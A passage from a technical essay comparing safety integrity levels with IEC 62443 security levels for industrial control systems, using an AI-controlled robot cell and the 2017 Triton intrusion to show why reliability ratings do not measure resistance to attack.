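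Severity is fairly easy to score because the plant already has a scale for it. Likelihood is harder because no database of cyberattack frequencies exists, so the team mostly ranks scenarios against one another. "Necessary resilience" therefore depends heavily on the team's judgement. The chapter on the two standards raises a similar problem with access control, which IEC 61511 requires without indicating who should have access. Plants might differ, for example, on whether to include their private security guards.

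According to a note to clause 8.2.4, the plant's owner, rather than the supplier, usually has the information needed for the assessment, so the duty may fall on the owner. The robot cell's manufacturer may also lack this information, because it may never see the factory network that the AI controller will join.

The 2021 edition of the machinery standard IEC 62061 added a subclause called "Security aspects", which is about a page long at most. IEC's summary of the version amended in March 2026 still refers readers to a technical report, IEC TR 63074, for specific measures, although IEC has had a technical specification with the same number since 2023.

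### Ladkin's criticism and the reply

The chapter on the two standards argues that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve cybersecurity. It compares the standard's clauses with weaknesses that the research institute Chatham House reported at nuclear plants in 2015, none of which IEC 61508 would oblige a plant to fix. Staff had plugged phones into USB ports in the control room to charge them. In 1992, a maintenance contractor working remotely had loaded malware into a plant from an infected computer. Equipment at critical sites still used factory-set passwords.

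Ladkin's article on duty of care identifies a narrower omission in IEC 61508, which recommends that designers write security requirements but does not require these to address the threats found, or the finished system to fulfil them. In England, by Ladkin's account, the Health and Safety Executive has long used conformity with the standard as a guide when deciding on enforcement after an injury. But a company's duty of care extends to harm that attackers could cause through its systems, so a company could do everything the standard requires and still fail in its legal duty.

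The criticism is right about security measures, but a mandatory clause of IEC 61508 does require designers to reduce the risk from the hazards they identify, whatever the cause. If a hostile command could drive the arm into a worker, the designer must reduce that risk, perhaps with the scanner and an automatic stop. However, no clause requires the designer to protect the stop itself from whoever sent the command. Hazard analysis is poorly suited to finding that weakness because it comes before anyone has designed the safety controller. The draft's item l), which extends the analysis to all relevant phases, could help if designers return to the question once the safety controller exists.

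*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019), a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, reports that the teams revising the standard had two incompatible proposals. Ladkin wanted to make a cybersecurity risk analysis mandatory, require designers to write and fulfil security requirements, and have all of this documented. The rival proposal would have removed cybersecurity from the standard's requirements. Its supporters compared security with electrical safety, which has its own standards and which IEC 61508 does not mention explicitly. The comparison is weak because an attacker, unlike faulty insulation, can deliberately switch off the scanner before someone is hurt.

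A more moderate reply is that IEC 61508 should require designers to consider security but leave the details to other standards. Andrew Banks argued along these lines in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* (2019), a thread on the same list, and praised the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 for taking this approach. The slow pace of revision supports the argument, because a separate security standard can change without waiting for the next edition of IEC 61508. IEC (2010) published the second edition in April 2010, and the final vote on its successor closed more than sixteen years later. Any detailed list of countermeasures in the 2010 text would have predated the discovery of Stuxnet.

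But this reply doesn't answer Ladkin's main point. A rule that designers must fulfil the security requirements they have written contains no technical detail, so it would not go out of date. In the same thread, Ladkin (2019) supported Banks's approach, provided that IEC 61508 stated where designers must consider security and what they must document for operators. Thomas (2019), also replying there, assumed that a duty to consider security would include a duty to mitigate the hazards found, and he considered this satisfactory for a safety standard. He warned, though, that developers would have no approved way of showing compliance. The duty would also rule out most off-the-shelf components where a system needed very strong evidence of safety. These problems are a better argument against Ladkin's proposal than the comparison with electrical safety.

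Neither side seems to have got what it wanted. From December 2019, Ladkin cut back his work on the revision because he was unhappy with how the teams had handled the issue. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (Ladkin, 2022) described cybersecurity as "essentially completely left out" of that year's draft. By 2025, the draft required designers to consider malevolent action, so the proposal to delete the subject had failed. However, the published scope of the final draft does not include the mandatory protection Ladkin wanted.

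### What the robot cell's designer must write down

Few machine builders work directly to IEC 61508, but if the designer did apply the 2010 edition to the whole cell, its security clauses would produce the following:

| Item | Status under IEC 61508:2010 | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards under malevolent or unauthorised action | Required where reasonably foreseeable | Someone sends the arm towards a worker at the open side |
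| Security threats analysis | Recommended if such action is reasonably foreseeable | A dismissed contractor or a remote intruder |
| Vulnerability analysis and security requirements | Recommended once threats are known | An unchanged maintenance password |
| Security entry in the software safety manual | Required for any measures taken | Password protection on the safety controller |
| Defences against the attacker | Not required by the security clauses | Separate networks, or checks for altered software |

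Some measures that IEC 61508 requires against mistakes will also slow an attacker, but the designer does not have to check whether they are enough. The designer could record the hostile command as a hazard, rely on the scanner and the automatic stop to reduce the risk, and leave out both recommended analyses. The maintenance password could then stay unchanged, and the contractor could use it to raise the speed limit stored in the safety controller. In a process plant, clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511 would have required someone to look for such weaknesses, and clause 11.2.12 would have required the design to withstand the risks they found.

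## Why a safety integrity level does not measure resistance to attack

A safety integrity level (SIL) only limits dangerous failures, and engineers check it against the rates at which parts break down on their own. Someone who reads "SIL 3" on a data sheet may mistake it for a sign of general sturdiness. But a contractor with an old maintenance password could still log in to a safety controller that has an excellent safety rating.

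### The target figures

IEC 61508 states the limit in one of two ways, depending on how often an event, called a demand, requires the safety function to act. In low-demand use, demands come at most once a year, as with a valve that opens only in an emergency, and the measure is the average probability that the function fails dangerously on demand. For functions that face more frequent demands, or that keep a machine safe continuously, the measure is the average number of dangerous failures per hour. The robot cell's automatic stop is a high-demand function because workers step through the open side several times a shift.

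These are the targets in the 2010 edition:

| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, paraphrases the low-demand target for SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure in ten demands, and for SIL 2 as at most one in a hundred. For functions that run continuously, the targets are hourly failure rates. A function at the highest rate allowed for SIL 2 fails dangerously about once in 114 years, so a company with 114 such functions should expect roughly one dangerous failure a year.

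The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC keeps both limits in its 2025 draft of the third edition and explains that they represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve.

A simple calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose that the sensor, logic and valve of a low-demand function together fail dangerously, without anyone noticing, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A technician tests the whole loop once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average it lasts half a year before the technician finds it. The average probability that the function is out of action when a demand arrives is therefore

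2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴,

which is within the SIL 3 band. A SIL 3 claim also has to meet requirements on the structure of the hardware and on how engineers developed it.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is correct and constant, that the technician does the test every year and finds every fault, that the equipment stays within its heat and vibration limits, and that nobody changes the software. Any of these assumptions can be wrong for innocent reasons, and a careful engineer leaves a margin for that. But the formula has no term for someone deliberately making the function fail, so the result is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ whether the maintenance password is long and secret or posted on the cabinet door.

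### Random failures, design faults and attacks

This kind of arithmetic suits random hardware failures. If a manufacturer counts how many of its thousands of relays in service stick each year, the total is a fair guide to next year, because counting the failures does not change how often they occur. The hourly figures for machinery safety functions apply to these failures. Malm and colleagues explain that the software and the design have to meet qualitative requirements instead.

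Systematic faults are different because every copy of the product has them. If a thousand controllers have the same programming error, they all fail whenever the triggering condition occurs, not at random times. The IEC accepts in the 2025 draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows a manufacturer to treat a safety function as achieving the target figure if the manufacturer has met all of the standard's requirements, which become stricter as the SIL rises. The figure attached to SIL 3 software is therefore a convention based on industrial experience of which working methods produce good enough software.

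Most attacks on software exploit a systematic fault, since a vulnerability is usually a design flaw, but an attacker triggers the fault deliberately rather than by chance. For example, if a safety controller misbehaves on one of a billion possible messages and receives one random message per second, it will take about 32 years on average to receive the one that triggers the fault. An attacker who knows which message that is needs to send it only once. Years of trouble-free service are therefore good evidence that the flaw will rarely cause an accident by chance, but hardly any evidence that an attacker couldn't exploit it.

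An attacker can also cause the same failure repeatedly. Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* (2017) gives the example of a programmable device that cuts the electricity in a large building when current leaks to earth. Experience suggests that the device malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis uses that figure. An intruder reprograms the device to malfunction, somebody notices and resets it, and the intruder reprograms it again the next day. The device now malfunctions once a day, although its hardware is as reliable as before.

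A SIL currently contains no judgement about attacks, not even one made by convention, because IEC 61508 does not require stricter security work at each higher SIL. IEC could in principle add such requirements and treat attacks as it treats systematic faults. It would accept that nobody can calculate the probability of an attack, and let manufacturers claim the target if they had done the required work, which would give the claim some basis. Strict development does help security, because software with fewer errors tends to have fewer vulnerabilities, but the SIL does not indicate how many remain.

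### Two switches and one attacker

Engineers reach low failure probabilities largely by using two or more components for the same job. In the robot cell, either of the two power switches can stop the arm if the other sticks. Suppose that each switch fails on one demand in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

Real switches are seldom fully independent. Both may come from the same bad batch, overheat in the same cabinet, or suffer from the same technician's mistake. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and a simple way to account for them is to assume that a fixed share of each switch's failures will affect both. With an illustrative share of 5 percent, the probability becomes

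0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about fifty times worse than the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third switch of the same type would barely help if those causes would disable it too.

Now suppose the contractor changes the safety controller so that it never sends either switch the command to open. The probability that both fail to cut the power is then 1. The switches would still open on command, so their reliability data remain accurate but are irrelevant to that probability.

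A designer who does not yet know whether the contractor has done this might want to combine the two kinds of risk. If *a* is the probability that such an attack is in place when a worker steps in, the overall probability of failure is roughly *a* + 5 × 10⁻⁵. Even if *a* is one in a thousand, the total is about 1.05 × 10⁻³, slightly higher than the probability of failure for a single switch that nobody has attacked. The pair's probability of failure stays near 5 × 10⁻⁵ only if *a* is well below that figure, and no reliability test can demonstrate that it is.

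Using switches from two manufacturers would reduce common-cause failures, since a bad batch would no longer affect both. It would not stop an attacker who controls the logic that commands them. A second stop circuit, wired separately and inaccessible from the contractor's login, would help against that attacker even if it used identical switches. A designer therefore has to check separately whether two channels can fail from the same cause and whether one person can access both.

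In *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security*, Walkington and Sugavanam (2019) point out that an attack can also extend past a single safety function and affect many systems at once, including the fire pumps and communications that a plant would need in an emergency. They suggest that a plant's security level, a grade based on the attacker that its defences should resist, may therefore often have to be higher than its SIL. Their argument is about consequences and does not provide a way to convert one grade into the other. Malm and colleagues, citing IEC TS 63074, report that there is no direct correlation between the two.

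### Checksums and authentication codes

Safety controllers often exchange messages over a network, where electrical interference can corrupt them. A common defence is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender calculates a short number from the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the numbers differ.

A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so if interference thoroughly scrambles a message, the chance that the damaged content matches its checksum is about one in 4.3 billion. A CRC does even better against some common kinds of damage, and it detects any single burst of errors no longer than 32 bits. This is excellent protection against noise, and it takes very little computation.

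A 32-bit checksum does not protect against someone who alters messages on purpose. The method of calculation is public, so an attacker who changes a speed limit from 250 to 2,500 millimetres per second can also attach a correct checksum for the new message. The checksum will match when the receiver tests it, so the chance of the false message getting through rises from one in 4.3 billion to certainty, unless some other check stops it.

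An attacker who intercepts a valid message can alter it and correct its CRC checksum to match, even if part of the calculation, such as the starting value, is secret. This works because flipping particular bits of a message always flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the starting value and the rest of the content.

A message authentication code closes this gap. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a tag from the message. Without the key, even an attacker who has seen many messages with their tags can only guess the right tag for a new message. Each guess at a 32-bit tag has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right, which may not be enough protection if the receiver allows unlimited attempts, but a 128-bit tag makes guessing infeasible.

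A message authentication code protects messages only as long as the key stays secret. A contractor with access to the computer that stores the key can produce valid messages. An attacker could also record a genuine message and send it again later, so the authenticated content needs a counter or a time stamp.

Malm and colleagues recommend cryptographic integrity protection for control and measurement traffic, but not encryption. Operators must always be able to see what a machine is doing, and encrypting its traffic could interfere with that. Checking integrity also takes less computing power than encryption, which matters for industrial equipment that stays in use for 10 to 15 years. For configuration data, which has no strict time limits, Malm and colleagues recommend both integrity protection and encryption. They also list CRC among the integrity checks that can support both safety and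 cybersecurity, but CRC supports cybersecurity only if the term includes protection against accidental corruption.

OPC UA Safety carries safety messages over OPC UA, a widely used system for industrial data. Its specification, from an industry group called the OPC Foundation, "does not describe any measures which will lower the risk of malevolent attacks". Whoever builds the final application must carry out a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443. In the foundation's view, the specification can't be used meaningfully unless the risk from attacks is adequately reduced. The foundation's compliance tests don't cover security, on the assumption that the underlying communication methods already provide enough.

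The division of labour makes sense because OPC UA can sign and encrypt messages, and there is little point in doing so twice. However, a factory can configure an OPC UA connection without signing or encryption. A product could then pass every OPC UA Safety test and still run on a network where the assumption behind those tests is false.

### Whether an attack can have a probability

A designer with a trustworthy value for *a* could add it to the failure probability of the two switches. Security specialists disagree about whether such a value exists.

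Cusimano and Gale argue that the likelihood of a deliberate act can be estimated, although they have heard people call this impossible. They break the likelihood into smaller parts using the Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) model. The model starts with how often a potential attacker comes into contact with the system and the probability that the attacker then acts, which together give the frequency of attempts. It then compares the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences to estimate how many attempts succeed.

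This example for the robot cell uses invented numbers. An outsider reaches the safety controller's login page once a month, one in a hundred of these outsiders tries to do harm, and half of the attempts succeed. The result is 12 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.06 successful attacks a year, or one in about 17 years. If only one in ten thousand tries to do harm, the result is one successful attack in about 1,700 years. The highest failure rate that SIL 2 permits, one in 114 years, lies between these results. A designer would have very little evidence for judging which guess about strangers' intentions is closer to the truth.

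Cusimano and Gale also argue from practice that the people who protect the Olympic Games have to assess the risk of attack somehow before they can begin their work. This is true, but planners can decide where to put guards by ranking threats, without knowing whether the probability of an attack is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. The workshops Cusimano and Gale recommend also mostly produce rankings.

Ladkin objects to using probability here at all. How likely someone is to activate a vulnerability depends mostly on social factors, and these can change a great deal while the engineering stays the same. An intruder with everything in place may attack because of a quarrel with a lover, and no engineering method can estimate how likely that is. Ladkin would instead record how far a vulnerability has advanced towards use, on a scale of five levels:

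1. Nobody knows about the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows about it, but no exploit exists, meaning no working way to use it.
3. An exploit exists.
4. A way exists to get the exploit into this particular system.
5. The exploit is in the system and only has to run.

The assessment combines this level with the severity of the possible harm. It also records whether an attack must modify the system, and whether it needs a person to trigger it or can run by itself. Ladkin calls the approach "possibilistic" because it is based on what an attacker could do with the means available, not on how often attackers do it.

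The scale deals well with newly found flaws. A vulnerability in the robot cell's safety controller could move from level 1 to level 3 within days if a researcher publishes it and someone else writes an exploit, even though neither the controller nor any figure in its reliability report has changed. Probabilities are also hard to estimate because attackers adapt. If a factory strengthens the login that intruders used last year, they may turn to the supplier's remote connection, so last year's count of attacks is a poor guide to next year's. Walkington and Sugavanam similarly say that historical data are mostly unavailable and may be of limited use for forecasting anyway.

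But Ladkin's scale leaves out how likely an attack is, which a designer needs to know. Two identical vulnerabilities at level 4, one in a toy factory and one in a chemical plant that a hostile state has been watching, could have the same severity if each could kill one worker. Most people would fix the one in the chemical plant first because someone is more likely to attack it. Ladkin wants to keep that kind of judgement out of the engineering assessment. Level 1 is also awkward, since nobody can assess a particular flaw that nobody has found. Ladkin suggests estimating how many such flaws a system contains, as software engineers do with undiscovered bugs.

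Some of the disagreement is about the word "probability". It can sensibly mean a degree of belief about a single event, and Malm and colleagues use "likelihood" in roughly this way to express uncertainty about a cyberattack. Some attacks also behave a little like random failures. Malware that spreads to any vulnerable office computer hits companies at a rate an insurer could count, at least until the next version appears. An attack by a contractor with a grudge against one factory has no comparable rate.

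FAIR is a reasonable way to decide which weakness to fix first, and it makes people state their guesses. Ladkin is right that its result is not the same kind of quantity as a relay's failure rate. Adding an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred to a carefully measured 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives a total that is little more than the estimate. A SIL includes no such estimate, so even a firm supporter of FAIR has no grounds for treating a SIL as a measure of resistance to attack. Cusimano and Gale themselves warn that a SIL rating does not make a safety system immune to physical or cyber threats.

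### The Triton intrusion

In 2017 intruders installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The Tricon controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system. The United States government attributes the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

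A safety controller of this kind does not run the process. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes an American analysis which concluded that a degraded safety system will not make a correctly functioning process misbehave, but that the malware could be very damaging if combined with a second attack on the process itself. The intruders could remove the plant's protection, but an accident would still have required something else to go wrong, by chance or on purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, describes an indictment's allegation, which no court has tested, that the intruders designed the malware to make the system operate unsafely while appearing normal.

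The intruders were discovered because of their mistakes. The FBI reports that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several safety controllers detected, and that the plant automatically went to a safe state. The indictment refers to two emergency shutdowns. *ICS Information Security Assurance Framework 8*, from the security company NSFOCUS, reproduces a more specific finding from the original investigation, that application code failed a validation check between redundant processing units.

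The safety design deserves some credit for this, because the controllers found a disagreement and stopped the plant, as they should after a hardware fault. But comparing processors can reveal only differences between them. Malware that changed every processor consistently might have passed this check, just as one command can disable both switches in the robot cell. Andrew Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity and architecture, told Control Global that without the shutdown the malware would probably have gone unnoticed (*First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, 2018).

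TÜV Rheinland (2006), a German testing company, certified version 10.2.1 of the Tricon controller as suitable for applications up to SIL 3. The controller has three channels that vote two out of three, so it can keep working correctly when one fails. The inspection covered failure modes, reliability data, the calculated probability of failure on demand, electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and software. It dealt mainly with two new modules for a system the company had already approved. None of the standards it applied was a security standard. They included the first edition of IEC 61508, whose clause on hazard analysis did not yet refer to malevolent action, and standards on fire alarms, furnaces and boilers.

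*Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the American government's team for industrial control systems, lists versions 10.0 to 10.4 as affected. That range includes the certified version, but none of these accounts gives the exact version at the plant.

As a condition of use, TÜV Rheinland required users to take the manufacturer's manuals into account. Schneider Electric's security instructions call for an isolated network and locked cabinets, and they forbid leaving the controller's physical key switch in the position that permits reprogramming. Kling said that the plant had connected the safety system to a wider network and left the switch in that position. Someone defending the certificate could fairly argue that the plant broke the conditions of use, and a plant that had followed them would have been much harder to attack. But these conditions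 are security measures, and the SIL calculation does not include an estimate of how often people ignore them.

The product also had weaknesses. ICS-CERT described two flaws in how the controller protected its memory, both of which the malware targeted, although Control Global had reported in January 2018 that the malware did not use any inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's devices. Government and company investigators found the flaws while studying the malware. Since version 10.2.1 is among the affected versions, the flaws had probably been in the product since at least 2006. At this plant, the flaws went from level 1 to level 5 on Ladkin's scale, while the SIL 3 rating stayed the same.

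Schneider Electric's product page, *Tricon*, states that the platform has logged more than a billion hours with no failure on demand. The Triton attack is consistent with this record, because both shutdowns brought the plant to a safe state and the accounts describe no emergency in which the controllers failed to act. However, the record would be just as good if intruders had controlled a Tricon for months and no emergency had occurred in that time.

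Schneider Electric has since obtained a separate security certification for a later model, the Tricon CX. The ISASecure certificate for version 12 confirms that it meets IEC 62443 requirements at capability security level 1, the lowest of the standard's four levels. This level covers protection against casual or accidental violations, which would not include an intrusion like the one in 2017.

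## Security levels, zones and conduits in IEC 62443

Unlike a SIL, the Tricon CX certificate grades a product by the attacker it should withstand. Its levels come from IEC 62443, a series of standards that IEC works on with the International Society of Automation. The series covers the security of industrial automation and control systems, the networked equipment that runs factories, power stations and similar sites. A designer using IEC 62443 starts from the equipment and whoever might get into it, rather than from a hazard such as a swinging arm, as in ISO 12100.

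### Owners, integrators and component makers

Security depends on several companies, and IEC 62443 has separate parts for them:

| Role | In the robot cell | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner, or "asset owner" | The company that runs the factory | 2-1 on the owner's security programme; approval of the risk assessment under 3-2 (2020) |
| Integrator or service provider | The firm that builds the cell into the factory or maintains it | 2-4 on service providers; 3-2; 3-3 (2013) on complete control systems |
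| Component maker | The manufacturer of the safety controller | 4-1 (2018) on secure development; 4-2 (2019) on technical features |

A weakness can remain because responsibility is split between these roles. Part 3-3 requires a control system to let authorised staff add, disable and remove accounts. A manufacturer can meet that requirement in full, but someone at the factory still has to delete the dismissed contractor's account, and the owner's security programme has to cover that task. Part 4-1 applies only to whoever develops and maintains the product, not to the integrator or the user.

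### The robot cell in zones

Part 3-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) defines a zone as a group of assets based on risk or on other criteria, such as function, location, required access or the organisation responsible. A conduit is a logical group of communication channels that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. Every asset in the system belongs to a zone or a conduit. This division lets a factory spend the most on protecting its most important equipment. It also means that an intruder who gets into one zone still has to cross a conduit to reach the next.

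Part 3-2 calls for separating control equipment from office systems, and safety-related equipment from everything else. It also calls for separate zones for wireless devices, devices that connect only temporarily (such as a maintenance laptop), and devices that connect from outside networks. If a designer cannot separate the safety equipment, the whole zone counts as safety-related. A robot maker that puts the safety controller and the motion controller on one circuit board would therefore have to protect both to the standard the safety controller needs.

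The robot cell is easier to divide because its controllers are separate. One reasonable partition has five zones:

| Zone | Contents |
|---|---|
| Safety | Scanner, door switch, emergency stop button, safety controller, power switches |
| Motion | Motion controller and motor drives |
| AI | AI controller and cameras |
| Maintenance | A technician's laptop, while connected |
| Factory network | Production planning and the suppliers' remote connections |

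These conduits link them:

| Conduit | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| AI to motion | Planned paths; arm position and fault messages in return |
| Safety to motion | Low-speed and stop signals; arm status in return |
| Safety to AI | A signal that a person is present; nothing in return |
| Maintenance to safety | New settings, such as the speed limit near people |
| Factory network to AI | Orders and software updates; logs and images in return |

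No channel carries anything from the AI zone into the safety zone, so an intruder who takes over the AI controller cannot use it to change the speed limit. The safety zone does receive the arm's status, however. If the safety controller relied on that status to detect excessive speed, an intruder in the motion zone could drive the arm too fast while reporting a low speed. A separate speed sensor inside the safety zone would avoid this.

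Malm and colleagues show that a designer can divide a single safety function further by putting the sensor, the logic and the output in three separate zones joined by two conduits. If the zones and conduits have similar requirements, one assessment can cover them all. If another safety function with stricter requirements uses the same link, the designer has to separate the two functions or protect the link to meet the stricter requirements.

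### Security levels

IEC 62443 describes how much protection a zone or conduit needs by the attacker it should resist:

| Security level (SL) | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violations |
| 2 | Intentional attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Intentional attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
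| 4 | Intentional attack with sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and high motivation |

There is also a level 0, for zones that need no protection.

In these descriptions, skill, means and motivation rise together, but in real attackers they often don't. The dismissed contractor has almost no resources and uses the simplest means, a remembered password, but knows the safety controller well and may be highly motivated. None of the four levels describes this person. A cautious designer would choose SL 3 because of the contractor's skills, but much of the extra protection at that level addresses sophisticated methods that the contractor doesn't need.

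Each level can describe three things. The target level (SL-T) is what a zone needs according to the risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is what a component or system can provide when properly configured, without help from other defences. The achieved level (SL-A) is what the finished installation provides. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019), the European edition of part 3-3, covers only capability levels.

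The capability on a data sheet is only one part of the evidence about a machine's security. Suppose the cell's safety zone has a target of SL 3, and the factory buys a safety controller with a capability of SL 3. If the technicians share one old password, the achieved level will be well below 3, although the certificate remains correct. But a controller with a lower capability may be good enough in a locked cabinet behind a well-configured firewall, because IEC 62443 allows such compensating countermeasures.

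### How a factory sets the target

The risk assessment in part 3-2 has seven steps:

1. The team identifies the system, its boundary and every point of access.
2. It makes an initial assessment of the worst that could happen if someone compromised the system. Existing safety analyses are a good source for this.
3. It divides the system into zones and conduits.
4. It compares the initial risk with the risk that the organisation tolerates. A detailed assessment is mandatory only if the initial risk is higher.
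5. For each zone and conduit, it identifies threats and vulnerabilities, estimates consequences and likelihood as if there were no defences, and sets the target level. It then takes existing defences into account, estimates the remaining risk, and adds countermeasures if that risk is still too high.
6. It documents the security requirements, with drawings of the zones and the assumptions about the surroundings and likely attackers.
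7. The owner's management reviews and approves the results.

For the safety zone, the team might list the contractor as a threat, the unchanged password as a vulnerability, and a worker's death as the consequence. A consequence that severe would probably make the risk intolerable even if the likelihood were low. The team might then set a target of SL 3, close the remote login and give every technician a personal account. IEC 61508 recommends this analysis but does not require it.

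Step 5 requires an estimate of likelihood, which Ladkin wants to keep out of engineering assessments. IEC accepts any kind of estimate, subjective or objective, in words or numbers. Its sample risk matrices and its annex on security levels are informative, not mandatory, and Malm and colleagues note that a factory may replace step 5 with another method. This flexibility avoids false precision, but two competent teams could set different targets for identical cells.

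The organisation also decides how much risk is tolerable, although IEC advises it to consider legal requirements. If the remaining risk is too high, the owner may accept it or transfer it instead of adding countermeasures. Insurance is a sensible way to transfer financial risk, but it does not protect a worker standing at the open side of the cell, so machine safety law has to set a limit that the owner cannot waive.

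### The seven foundational requirements

IEC 62443 groups its technical requirements under seven headings, the foundational requirements. Stricter versions apply at higher levels, as these examples from part 3-3 show:

| Foundational requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | From SL 3, people logging in over an untrusted network need more than one proof of identity |
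| Use control | At SL 4, the system can require two people to approve an action that could seriously affect the process |
| System integrity | From SL 3, cryptographic checks detect changes to messages |
| Data confidentiality | From SL 2, the system can keep information secret when it crosses an untrusted network |
| Restricted data flow | From SL 2, the boundary of a zone blocks all traffic except what someone has specifically allowed |
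| Timely response to events | From SL 2, the system supports continuous monitoring for security breaches |
| Resource availability | From SL 1, the system can keep working in a reduced mode while an attacker floods it with traffic |

A target can be a single number or a list of seven, one for each heading. The robot cell's safety zone might need level 3 for system integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, since its messages contain few secrets.

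Part 3-3 requires communication integrity at every security level but cryptographic protection only from SL 3. A network built to SL 2 may therefore still rely on ordinary checksums for its safety messages, and an attacker can recalculate these after changing a message.

### Security measures and essential functions

Security measures meant to keep intruders out can also block someone who needs to stop a machine. IEC 62443 addresses this with a general rule that security measures must not adversely affect essential functions, which are those needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. They include safety functions, ordinary control, and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment.

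The rule appears in several detailed requirements. A control system normally blocks a user after repeated failed logins, but operator stations that people need in an emergency should be exempt. From SL 3, the boundary of a zone must be able to block all communication if its own protection fails, but this must not interfere with safety functions. Malm and colleagues give the example of a system that responds to an attack by refusing remote commands, including a remote emergency stop. In their table of conflicts between safety and security, they state that an emergency stop must always be available.

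In the robot cell, this means the emergency stop button should work without a login, even while the factory is isolating its network. An intruder could press it too, but that would only stop production.

Ordinary control is also an essential function, and disconnecting a suspect AI controller would interrupt it. The robot cell can tolerate this because the arm can simply stop. For a machine that needs continuous control to stay safe, the designer would have to provide another controller before allowing a security system to disconnect the first.

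### Why SL 3 is not SIL 3

SILs and security levels both run from 1 to 4, but a SIL applies to one safety function, whereas a security level applies to a zone or conduit. The robot cell's safety zone contains parts of several safety functions and its AI zone contains none, but both need a security level. SL 3 also has no failure rate that a designer could compare with the target failure rate for SIL 3.

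The methods for choosing the levels also differ. Under ISO 13849-1, the designer considers how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If a technician enters the fenced area for only ten minutes a month, the low exposure reduces the required reliability of the safety function. But an intruder who can see the cell's camera images can wait for those ten minutes to attack, so a low reliability requirement does not justify a low security level. A SIL 3 function built from hard-wired relays, with no programmable parts or network connection, may in turn need little protection against remote attackers.

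Walkington and Sugavanam still come closest to proposing a mapping, suggesting that the security level (SL) may have to be higher than the SIL. They add that SIL usually relates to the risk to an individual, whereas SL may relate to the wider risk to society. Bassett (2025), in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, likewise warns that an attack can cause several hazards at once, with consequences that traditional analyses may have missed.

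That is a good reason to take attacks on safety equipment seriously, but it doesn't support a numerical rule. "Higher" has no clear meaning when one scale is based on failures and the other on attackers. Taken literally, the rule would also require SL 5 for a SIL 4 function, but SL 5 doesn't exist. The argument is also weaker for a plant with well-separated zones, which are meant to stop one attack from spreading to many systems.

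The SIL and the target security level are loosely connected, because severe consequences tend to raise both. Under part 3-2, safety-related zones are also expected to need more protection than ordinary ones. A SIL 3 requirement is therefore a useful warning in step 2 of the risk assessment that a compromise could be serious, but the team still has to work out who might attack and how.

### The draft amendments of 2026

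In March 2026, CENELEC circulated draft amendments to the two parts for component makers, with comments due by 5 June. The amendments would change the European editions, mainly to align them with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. The European catalogue lists August 2027 as the publication date for both.

The draft for part 4-1 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) adds security risk management to the practices developers must follow. It also adds a process for deciding which requirements apply to a product, and requires products to be "secure by default", meaning securely configured on installation for their intended use and surroundings. A safety controller shipped with the same maintenance password as every other unit would be hard to justify under that requirement.

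The draft for part 4-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* adds a full method for evaluating components. It specifies when each requirement applies, what counts as meeting it, and what evidence the evaluator needs. This should make certificates from different laboratories easier to compare.

The same draft, for part 4-2, redefines "security level" as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". In the 2020 edition of part 3-2, the term means a measure of confidence that a system, zone or conduit is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. The new definition is weaker but more realistic, because an evaluator can check whether a measure is present but cannot show that a product has no vulnerabilities.

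### Harmful commands from an authorised component

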